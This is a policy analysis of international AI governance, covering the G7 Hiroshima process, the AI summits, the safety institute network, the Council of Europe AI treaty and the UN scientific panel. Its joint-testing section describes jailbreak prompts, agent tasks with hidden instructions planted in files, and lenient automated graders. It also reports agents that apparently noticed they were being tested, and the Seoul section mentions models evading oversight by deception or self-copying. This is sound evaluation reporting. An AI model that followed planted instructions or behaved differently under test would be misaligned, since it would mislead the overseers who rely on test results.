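Outside researchers have scored how well AI companies kept their promises to the White House. Doing the same for the Hiroshima process would be difficult, and the companies might resist it. According to Bogen and colleagues, University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 participants and met objections to their proposal to rank or score the reports.

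### How much overlaps with EU law

A company could report to the OECD with less effort if it could reuse its work for the EU's AI Act. In June 2026 the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 with the Act and with the EU's Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose models can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* (2026), by Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter, reports that EU rules cover the subject of 80% of the questions, and that 58% of those questions align strongly or partly with EU requirements.

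The 58% is a share of the 80%, so about 46% of all questions (0.80 × 0.58) align strongly or partially with EU rules. About 34% concern matters that EU rules cover, but the alignment is weak or absent. The remaining 20% have no counterpart in EU law. If CeSIA counted the 31 numbered questions, a company that already complies with EU rules would have useful material for about 14 of them.

That makes reporting easier for companies already subject to the Act, as Ségerie and Salter argue. But the 46% combines strong and partial alignment, and the article doesn't give separate figures. If most of the alignment is partial, companies may still have to write many of the answers from scratch.

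The figure is also limited because it measures how much of the questionnaire the EU rules cover, while a company that has completed the questionnaire needs to know how much of the EU rules the questionnaire covers. A form with a single question about cybersecurity could overlap completely with EU law and still leave out nearly everything the law requires. So the mapping can't show that a company with a Hiroshima report is close to complying with the Act, and the OECD warns participants that a report is not equivalent to compliance with any other framework.

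The better argument for having both EU regulation and Hiroshima reporting is that they inform different people. The evidence a company gives EU regulators can stay confidential, while its Hiroshima report is public. Customers and researchers can read the report, though they have to trust the company that it is accurate.

### The G7 since 2023, and the Friends Group

At the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, G7 leaders issued a statement on "AI for Prosperity", which dealt mainly with AI use by small businesses and governments and with AI's energy needs. In 2026, under the French presidency, the main step on the Hiroshima Process was the launch of version 2.0, with its simpler form for small and medium-sized firms. In both years, the G7 focused more on spreading AI and good practices than on tightening expectations for frontier developers, and the code still has the same 11 actions as in October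 2023.

The G7 has also sought support from other governments. In May 2024 Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group with 49 countries and regions. By January 2026 it had 57 countries and one region, according to Bogen and colleagues. On its *Hiroshima AI Process* page, the American civil-society group CAIDP counts 66 countries and regions by mid-March, along with 38 partner organisations, including CAIDP itself.

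The group grew quickly, probably because a government can join by declaring its support for safe, secure and trustworthy AI, without taking on any duty to regulate. Members get a place at meetings and some influence over what the group does next. In March 2026, they adopted an action plan for the year in Tokyo. But most of them had no part in writing the code they support.

Only about fifty countries met the conditions for reporting in the first round. The Friends Group had more countries than that by January 2026, so at least a few governments had endorsed a code under which their own companies couldn't report.

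## The AI summits and the network of AI safety institutes

The United Kingdom hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China's government attended, although Chinese companies can't report under the G7's code. The summits have no treaty or permanent secretariat. Each host picks the theme, invites the guests and leads the drafting of a declaration, which is soft law.

### Four declarations

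| Summit | Endorsed by | US, UK and China | On safety | On access and development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | All three | Study frontier risks together; base national policies on risk | Support for helping developing countries build AI capacity, with no programme attached |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | US and UK only | Work out thresholds for severe risk; link up safety institutes | AI education; joint research with developing countries |
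| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | China only | Praise for the earlier summits; more work on transparency and false information | Narrower digital divides; a platform for AI in the public interest |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations | All three | Voluntary sharing of tools and tests for trustworthy AI | Wider access to AI resources, skills and public services |

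At Bletchley, governments warned that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or a loss of human control. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists the original 28 countries and New Zealand, which joined a year later. The countries agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, but each could classify those risks in its own way. No country had to restrict anything, which helps explain how the United States and China could accept the same text.

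Four leading developers also agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the British safety institute this access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

In Seoul, ministers were more specific about two dangerous abilities a model might have: giving real help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces their statement. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit.

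Most of the Paris statement dealt with digital divides, market concentration, jobs and energy use. Its signatories also commended the safety work of the first two summits and noted the companies' voluntary promises, but they included no thresholds. China and India signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

The three largest players in the earlier disputes all returned for the New Delhi summit. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists the United States, China, the EU and the United Kingdom among those that endorsed its declaration. Secure and trusted AI is one of the declaration's seven pillars, alongside others such as access to AI resources, economic growth, science and skills. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the week as big on investment and "thinner on binding commitments". India's IT minister, Ashwini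 Vaishnaw, put the promised infrastructure investment at more than $250 billion, according to NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026).

Counts of the New Delhi Declaration's endorsers differ. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that Vaishnaw put the number at 86 countries and two international organisations. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives 89 countries and the EU, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 91 countries and organisations. Some governments may have joined after the summit closed, as New Zealand did with the Bletchley Declaration.

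The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a Swiss government page. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, as Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reports. The gap between summits has grown each time, from about six months between the first two to 16 months between New Delhi and Geneva.

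### Did more members push safety aside?

The number of endorsers doubled between Seoul and Paris and grew by about another half in New Delhi, while frontier risks took up less and less of the declarations. The newcomers may have cared more about access than about catastrophe, which fits Kerry and colleagues' view that people in poorer countries often treat AI governance as part of development. Consensus also requires satisfying the most reluctant signatory, and a larger group is more likely to include a very reluctant one.

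The first two summits don't fit this explanation well. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all endorsed the Bletchley warning about catastrophic harm. In Seoul, the statement by ministers from 27 countries went into much more detail on dangerous abilities than the leaders' declaration, which came from only ten countries, all rich, and the EU. Those ten countries had already listed innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety. Of the 27 countries, 25 had been at Bletchley, so the agenda broadened in Seoul with almost the same countries taking part.

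The choice of host better explains the change of subject. The United Kingdom called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, France called its the AI Action Summit and India called its the AI Impact Summit. France planned its programme in 2024, while Joe Biden was still president, so the change of government in Washington can't explain the programme's separate themes for public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Hosts also decide whom to invite. A host that wants to discuss development will probably invite more developing countries, so membership and agenda would change together even if the new members had no influence on the text.

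The United States didn't sign in Paris because its government had changed. Biden's government had endorsed both earlier declarations, but Donald Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry.

Britain objected for nearly the opposite reason, complaining that the Paris text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal well enough with national security. Critics suspected that the British government just wanted to stay close to Washington, which it denied. Taken at face value, the complaint is evidence that the text gave safety less weight than before, but it doesn't show whether the host or the guests were responsible.

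The network of AI safety institutes, which the leaders in Seoul had called for, provides a cleaner comparison because its membership didn't change. It began with ten members in November 2024 and still had the same ten in December 2025, when it dropped the word "safety" from its name. The US and British governments had dropped it from the names of their own institutes earlier that year. A change in those two governments' priorities probably explains the new names, since enlargement can't.

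The United States then endorsed the New Delhi declaration under the same president who had rejected the Paris text. The declaration was non-binding and, according to Vikaspedia's summary, emphasised respect for national sovereignty, so the administration could sign it without accepting any outside check on its policy.

On this evidence, the hosts and the US government did more to change the agenda than the newcomers. The case that the newcomers changed it would be much stronger if a draft from Paris or New Delhi showed that they had asked to remove a safety clause.

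### What the companies promised at Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day of the Seoul summit. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, also signed, although the Chinese government didn't endorse the summit's declarations. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), last updated in February 2025, lists four more companies that joined later, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba.

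AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, groups the commitments under three outcomes. First, a company assesses and manages the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before release. Second, it makes specific people responsible and gives them enough resources. Third, it tells the public how it is doing this, but may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. It should still share those details with trusted outsiders such as its home government.

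The first outcome contains a stopping rule, which the G7's code lacks. Each company has to define thresholds for "intolerable" risk (as quoted by Longterm Wiki) and explain how it will keep its models below them. If it can't find safeguards that work, it promises not to develop or deploy the model.

Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Some companies missed that deadline.

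The main weakness is that the company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Two companies could keep the promise while accepting very different risks, and a company under pressure from a rival could rewrite its framework before a model reached the old limit. The ministers' plan to identify thresholds of their own might have partly fixed this, because outsiders could then have compared each company's limit with a common one.

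### The International AI Safety Report

The Bletchley summit also led to a scientific report, now called the International AI Safety Report. After the summit, the British government told Parliament that this "State of the Science" report would gather the latest research on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of deep learning, leads it.

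About 100 independent experts contribute to each full edition. A writing team drafts the chapters from published research, and outside reviewers and an advisory panel comment on them. About 30 governments, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations nominate the panel's members, who for the first full edition included nominees from China, India, Kenya and the United States. Bengio and the writers have the final say on the content. They set out what the evidence supports and where experts disagree, but don't recommend policies. Staff at the British institute run the secretariat.

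Governments approve the summaries of Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports line by line, which is slow but makes it hard for them to disown the findings later. Yoshua Bengio's team gave up that advantage to publish the International AI Safety Report faster. It published an interim edition in May 2024, six months after the Bletchley summit, and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. It also published two short updates in late 2025 because a yearly report was falling behind the technology.

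The report has stayed focused on safety while the summits have moved to other subjects, probably because no summit host drafts it. It has also included more countries than the network of institutes. But governments have no duty to act on it, and the UN has since set up its own scientific panel.

### The network of institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two around the time of the Bletchley summit. At the Seoul summit, leaders said they aimed to connect these institutes, and ten founding members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists the founders as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South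 Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom took over as coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) pointed out that the new name omits "safety". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a "re-focus" on measurement and linked it to public trust and the adoption of AI. The founding statement had presented the network as a new phase of cooperation on AI safety.

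The network's practical work changed less than its name. It still studies how to test models for dangerous abilities, and it finished its first guidance on good practice in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, about 20 months after the network launched. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance is for outside evaluators and covers how to define a test's purpose, choose suitable benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), make results comparable, and draw out a model's best performance. This last step matters because a tester who gives up too early may conclude that a model can't do something when it can.

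Members have also published separate papers on harder questions. Canada's institute argues for publishing as much as possible about how a test was done, while withholding material on weapons or cyberattacks that could help an attacker. France's institute advises evaluators with little money to ask first what decision a test will inform and which results would change it.

### Three joint tests

The network has published three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024 on one of Meta's Llama models, which answered a set of questions much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

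*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second test, which examined safeguards in ten languages in February 2025. The organisers took 699 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Members translated them into nine other languages, and Singapore ran them on two models with public weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model graded the answers, and native speakers checked the grades.

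Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, but within about 10 to 15% of the English results for both models. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest. In some languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili, a model would give a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. An automatic grader can mistake the warning for a refusal. Vij and colleagues acknowledge that most results came from a single run, that few people checked each language, and that literal translations sometimes missed the cultural context.

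In the third test, in July 2025, the models worked as agents. Britain led a part on cybersecurity and Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of personal information, which Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe in detail. Two models each attempted 156 tasks per language, in nine languages, using simulated tools for things like reading files or sending money. The tasks put the agents in three situations:

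- **A harmful request**, such as finding a fake passport. The agent passed by refusing.
- **A harmless request with a trap**, such as a file that contained a hidden instruction to send money to a stranger. The agent passed by doing the job and ignoring the instruction.
- **A harmless request that could go wrong**, such as posting a batch of messages, one of which contained a password. The agent passed by leaving out the password or asking the user first.

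The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. In their best languages, they passed about 57% and 35%. Seah and colleagues found that even the best of these results were below the lowest-scoring category in the earlier chat test. They think agents may be harder to make safe, though the two tests used different models and tasks.

Those pass rates partly measure competence. An agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or by being unable to work the tools, and in English about 30% of the harmless tasks failed for the second reason. A more capable agent would avoid those failures, but it might also carry out harmful requests more effectively. The sample was also small, with 156 tasks for each model in each language. At that size, a pass rate of 40% has a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points, so many of the gaps between languages could be due to chance.

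The findings on automatic grading are more useful. The two grading models disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually more lenient. In one task the agent was told to move money out of stolen accounts, and the graders classed the request as harmless. The graders did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A regulator that relied on them would therefore miss the most failures in languages where few human experts are available to catch them.

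Some agents also seemed to notice that they were being tested. One created a fake identity for a US Social Security application, then remarked that people should use such simulations responsibly. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its test results are a poor guide to how it will behave with real users.

The institutes were more interested in improving their methods than in ranking products, and they kept the results anonymous. Vij and colleagues name the two models but don't say which did better, and Seah and colleagues don't name theirs. Anonymity may make it easier for members to cooperate, but it puts no pressure on a developer whose model did badly.

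### Who runs the tests, and who is missing

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) uses the published reports to record what each institute did. Singapore and the United Kingdom led and ran models in all three tests. Kenya, the only African member, checked and analysed the Kiswahili answers in the second test. For the third, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on phishing, impersonation and other fraud, but Singapore ran them on its own platform with its own scoring rules.

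Kenya had therefore gained some say over what the network tested, but there was no documentation that it could run or repeat a test itself. Adan and colleagues say that Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no dedicated computing power on the public record. They want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of a test.

Money isn't the whole explanation, because the reports don't show Canada running a model either. Adan and colleagues can't tell whether the two countries chose their roles, and a published report may leave out some of what a member did. Having one institute run everything is also practical, since small differences in set-up can make results hard to compare, but that doesn't require the same institutes to be in charge every time.

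The United States took part in the first two tests but not the third, although it remains a member. The network has no members from Latin America or the Middle East. India is not a member either, even though it hosted the 2026 summit and two of its languages, Hindi and Telugu, were among the three in which the graders did worst.

China's absence from the network matters most for frontier risks, because without China, joint tests can't reassure the US and Chinese governments about each other's models. To provide that reassurance, the network would also have to test the newest models and name them.

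## The Council of Europe treaty on AI

Unlike the declarations and codes described so far, which are soft law, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 but was still not in force in early December 2026.

The Council of Europe and the European Union are separate organisations. The Council dates from 1949, has 46 member states and works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. All 27 EU countries belong to it, as do others such as Norway, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The Council drafts treaties that each state can choose whether to ratify, but unlike the EU it doesn't make laws. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights.

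### What a state takes on when it joins

Suppose a city uses an AI system to decide who gets housing benefit, and the system turns down a family's claim. The Council of Europe treaty (2024) requires a state that has joined it to ensure that someone documents how the system works and how the city uses it. The family should be able to get enough of this information to contest the decision, and to complain to an authority that can deal with the complaint.

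The state also needs measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures apply from a system's design to its retirement and should be stricter where harm is more likely or more severe. They include monitoring, keeping records and, "where appropriate", testing a system before its first use. Each state must consider whether to ban or suspend some uses of AI but doesn't have to ban any. Other articles cover privacy, equality, transparency and the protection of courts and public debate. The treaty uses the OECD's definition of an AI system.

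Each party must assign an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. Within two years of joining, each party must also report to a Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of all the states that have joined, and continue reporting after that. This reporting is a legal obligation, whereas companies answer the G7's questionnaire voluntarily. The conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it cannot fine anyone or order a government to change its law.

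How much a state would have to change depends on the laws it already has. The Council of Europe (2024) states in its explanatory report that the drafters did not intend to create new human rights obligations. Most articles require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so existing laws on data protection or discrimination may be enough.

Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that such general wording doesn't necessarily make the obligations weak. A party's measures must be consistent with human rights law, and the European Court of Human Rights often consults other Council treaties when it interprets the European Convention. The court's judgments could therefore give a vague principle such as "human dignity and individual autonomy" a more exact meaning. That would take years, and the court has no jurisdiction over Canada, Japan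 or the United States.

### How the text changed during the talks

The Council of Europe began studying a possible treaty in 2019 and set up a negotiating committee in 2022. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which is based partly on interviews, reports that European Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until EU governments gave them a mandate in November 2022. Serious negotiation started in spring 2023 and took about a year.

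Besides the 46 members and the EU, eleven other states took part: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Argentina, Peru, Uruguay, Australia, Japan, Israel and the Holy See. The most disputed question was whether the treaty should cover private companies in the same way as public bodies. Successive drafts dealt with it as follows:

| Draft | Private companies | Rights of individuals |
|---|---|---|
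| June 2022 | Same coverage as public bodies | Rights to see records, to have a human review a decision and to know when one is dealing with AI |
| July 2023 | No direct coverage | Only the right to know remains |
| December 2023 | Several options, including equal coverage | Still under negotiation |
| March 2024 (final) | Each party chooses how to deal with them | No separate rights; states "seek to ensure" that people know |

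Hoxtell found that the Commission and the United States dominated the talks. Congress was still debating whether and how to regulate AI companies, and American officials didn't want a treaty to settle the question first. They pressed for one that covered only governments' own use of AI. By January 2024 the talks had stalled, and the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom were threatening not to sign, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024).

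Only the Council's 46 members had a vote. The United States still had influence because many members badly wanted it to join. The European Commission and a number of EU states, including France, Germany and Spain, put wide participation ahead of an ambitious text. They gave up little by doing this, since the EU's own AI Act would regulate companies on their territory whatever the treaty required.

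Inviting more states did affect the text, but which states they were probably mattered more than how many. Four of the five governments that threatened to stay out came from outside the Council. The fifth, the United Kingdom, is a member, so talks among the 46 members alone would have met the same objection from at least one government. Stoyanova points out that the states' negotiating positions are confidential, which makes it difficult to document how far any one government influenced the text.

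The secrecy also limited what non-governmental groups could do. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry had observer status, but the detailed bargaining took place in a drafting group open only to potential parties. Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process* cites a report by the news site Euractiv that the US government had proposed excluding these groups. The drafting group produced the final compromise on companies at the last moment. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy*, a report for the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, Ævarsdóttir (2024) complains that the full committee had no time to debate it meaningfully.

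### The choice on private companies

A company that runs a city's benefit system under contract acts for a public authority, so the treaty's duties apply to that work in full. The choice concerns companies acting on their own behalf, such as a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants or a developer that sells a chatbot.

Every party must "address risks and impacts" from these companies, and must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, such measures can be voluntary and don't have to include new legislation. A government could therefore probably argue that it was complying with a binding treaty partly by encouraging its developers to follow the G7 code. A party can also change its declaration at any time.

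Three declarations were on record in October 2026. Norway and the EU chose to apply the treaty's obligations to private companies, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". Ævarsdóttir had expected all the Council's member states to choose full application, leaving the looser option to countries outside Europe. That expectation was wrong, since Ukraine is a member state.

### Security, defence and research

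A party doesn't have to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, whether a public agency or a private firm carries them out. These activities must still respect international law, including human rights law. The drafters also tried to keep the exemption narrow. The treaty still covers ordinary police work when national security is not at stake, as well as civilian uses of systems built for both security and civilian purposes.

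If an intelligence service in a Council member state used facial recognition to identify people at a protest, it would still have to show under the European Convention that this was lawful, necessary and proportionate. But the government could decide that the new treaty's rules on records, risk assessment and complaints don't apply. Those rules would help outsiders discover a violation, so the exemption matters even though the underlying rights remain.

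Ævarsdóttir could have accepted a conditional opt-out for private companies but not a full exemption for national security. The European Convention already covers security measures and allows governments to restrict many rights when they can justify it. Her committee wanted the AI treaty to work the same way. It also proposed ten other changes, including protection for whistleblowers and a mention of human review, but the treaty that opened for signature contains none of them.

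The treaty excludes national defence. The non-European states probably had little to do with this exclusion, because the drafters took its wording from the Council's founding statute. The treaty also excludes research on systems not yet made available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most of the treaty's duties would therefore not apply to a laboratory training a dangerous model until it released the model or tested it in a way that put people's rights at risk.

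### Did the compromise hollow out the treaty?

Before the talks ended, civil-society groups argued against the compromise in an open letter, published as ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*. They asked negotiators to cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject blanket exemptions for security and defence. Companies build and run many of the systems that affect people's rights, so a treaty with firm rules only for public bodies misses much of the problem. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, expected such general provisions to lead each country to apply the treaty differently. It also objected that the draft didn't prohibit any use of AI outright.

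Defenders of the treaty reply that a stricter one would have had fewer members. When ministers adopted the text in May 2024, the Council's Secretary General, Marija Pejčinović Burić, presented it as a response to the need for a standard with support on several continents, according to Agence Europe's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on regulating AI*. The Council's 2020 feasibility study had already favoured a looser "framework" treaty because detailed rules might be premature, rigid ones might obstruct innovation, and states would be more willing to accept general ones.

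The AI Act strengthens this answer. The EU was going to have rules for companies anyway, so a strict treaty would have added most in places like Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States, whose governments were threatening not to sign. If they had refused, the strict version would have bound the EU and a few neighbours to do roughly what the EU was already planning.

However, the negotiators had more than two options. One late proposal would have covered companies by default and let a state opt out under strict conditions, provided it still addressed the risks. Campaigners suggested to US Secretary of State Antony Blinken that the US could take an exception for itself instead of asking "every other nation at the table to sacrifice safeguards". The final text allows no reservations except a limited one for federal states, and offers the looser option to every party. Ukraine has taken that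 option, although it wasn't among the governments reported to have threatened to stay out.

Ævarsdóttir hoped that reporting and peer pressure would make the treaty stronger over time. A state can strengthen its own declaration, and the drafters expected some to do so. Changing the treaty itself would be much harder, because an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. One government could block a rule requiring full coverage of companies, and each new party adds another possible veto. The parties could avoid this by writing a separate agreement for those willing to go further. A party that dislikes the treaty's direction can leave at about three months' notice.

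### Who has signed and who has ratified

The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council member states. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists these 21 as of 23 October 2026:

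| | Signed | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes | 15 May 2026 |
| Council of Europe members | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | None |
| Other states | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | None |

Even if four more signatories had ratified the next day, the treaty could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027.

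The EU's ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from Council members, because the EU is not a member. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately. Unless another Council member signs, the three will have to come from the 15 members in the table.

The treaty could still succeed despite its slow start. The Council's data-protection convention opened for signature in 1981, entered into force in 1985 and later attracted parties from outside Europe. Its cybercrime convention now has more than 70 parties. But the compromise on companies was meant to secure wide membership, and so far it has produced signatures, which don't oblige anyone to carry out the treaty.

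The EU joined without much difficulty. The European Commission (2025) proposed ratification in June 2025. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the European Parliament later gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The EU will carry out the treaty only through the AI Act and its other laws, so joining changes little for companies or people in the EU. Joining could matter more if the EU later cut back the AI Act, because the EU would still have to meet the treaty's general obligations.

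The United States signed the treaty on the first day, under President Joe Biden. The Trump administration has not ratified it, and the signature was still on the register in October 2026. The administration doesn't seem to have taken a public position on the treaty since 2025. Ratification looks unlikely because the administration endorsed only one of the last two summit declarations, although neither was binding.

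States that took no part in the negotiations, such as Brazil, India and Kenya, can't join yet. Once the treaty is in force, the Council can invite them, but only if every existing party agrees. Of the eleven states outside the Council that took part, six have not signed: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru.

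## The United Nations panel and Global Dialogue

Brazil, India and Kenya can't join the Council of Europe's treaty yet, but each has one vote in the United Nations General Assembly, just like the United States and China. The Assembly can't force its 193 members to regulate AI, because its resolutions to them are only recommendations. But it can create UN bodies, and in August 2025 it set up a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

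### From UNESCO to the General Assembly

UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics was the first UN text on the subject that nearly every government supported, and it is more specific than most later texts. UNESCO's member states, including China, agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring (rating people on their behaviour) or for mass surveillance. The United States wasn't a member at the time. The recommendation is soft law, though, like the OECD's.

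In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI, both without a vote. The United States led the first, in March, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. That resolution calls on states not to use AI systems that can't comply with human rights law. China led the second, in July, on capacity-building, or helping poorer countries get the skills, computing power and institutions they need to use and govern AI. Each country got the Assembly to endorse its preferred subject, and neither had to give up anything to support the other's text.

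That September, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they promised to create a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue. According to the UN's *FAQ* on the Dialogue, these commitments followed the advice of a UN advisory body, which had found that about a hundred states belonged to none of the major AI initiatives. The Compact did not settle who would sit on the panel or what either body could do. Spain and Costa Rica led negotiations on those terms from January to August 2025.

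The exclusion of military AI became firmer as the talks went on. In the second draft, which the UN (2025) circulated in June, the non-military domain appears only in a description of the Compact. The third draft applied the limit to the new resolution, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), restricts both the panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI. For example, the panel can assess how criminals or companies might use a model that is good at finding software flaws, but not how an army might use it.

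The Assembly adopted the text as resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, again without a vote. The Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries that often speaks jointly with China, said it had shown "considerable flexibility" and still wanted stronger capacity-building. The EU was pleased with the consensus and stressed the panel's scientific independence.

The Trump administration could have asked for a vote on the AI resolution but didn't. At the same meeting, according to the UN, it requested a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics and cast the only vote against it. Since it was willing to stand alone, it probably considered the AI resolution acceptable at that point, or at least not worth opposing.

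### Choosing the 40 members

The resolution required the Secretary-General to invite applications under published criteria and then recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint to the panel. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports more than 2,600 candidates. The recommended list had to balance regions and genders and include people from countries at different levels of technological development. UN employees couldn't apply. Members serve for three years and represent only themselves.

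No more than two panel members can share a nationality or an employer. The United States and China can therefore fill at most four of the 40 seats, although together they have about 90% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to the panel's report. The panel is thus far more representative of the world's countries than of the places where companies build frontier models.

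On 12 February 2026 the United States requested a recorded vote on the Secretary-General's list. The list received 117 votes in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 UN members didn't vote. Newsday reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China.

According to the UN's account of the meeting, the American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and urged it not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The panel has no power to regulate, so the objection makes more sense as a worry about what others might later use its findings to justify.

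Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine couldn't reject one person without opposing or abstaining on the other 39.

The resolution requires candidates to disclose their conflicts of interest when they are nominated, and members to keep disclosing them. However, it doesn't require the UN to publish these disclosures, and it doesn't specify which conflicts would disqualify someone. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties don't show that anyone changed a finding, but readers can't judge the risk without knowing who has which ties. In February, Britain had asked the members to publish their rules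 for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements, which would also have helped readers judge the risk.

### What the panel can do

The panel must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report each year, and it can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. It synthesises and analyses existing research. The resolution gives it no right to enter a laboratory, demand a company's data or test an unreleased model, so it depends heavily on what companies choose to publish and what outside researchers can find out.

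Governments can comment on the panel's work when its co-chairs brief the Assembly, up to twice a year. But the resolution does not let them approve the wording of reports. As with the International AI Safety Report, this means that findings can be published quickly, but governments can easily disown them.

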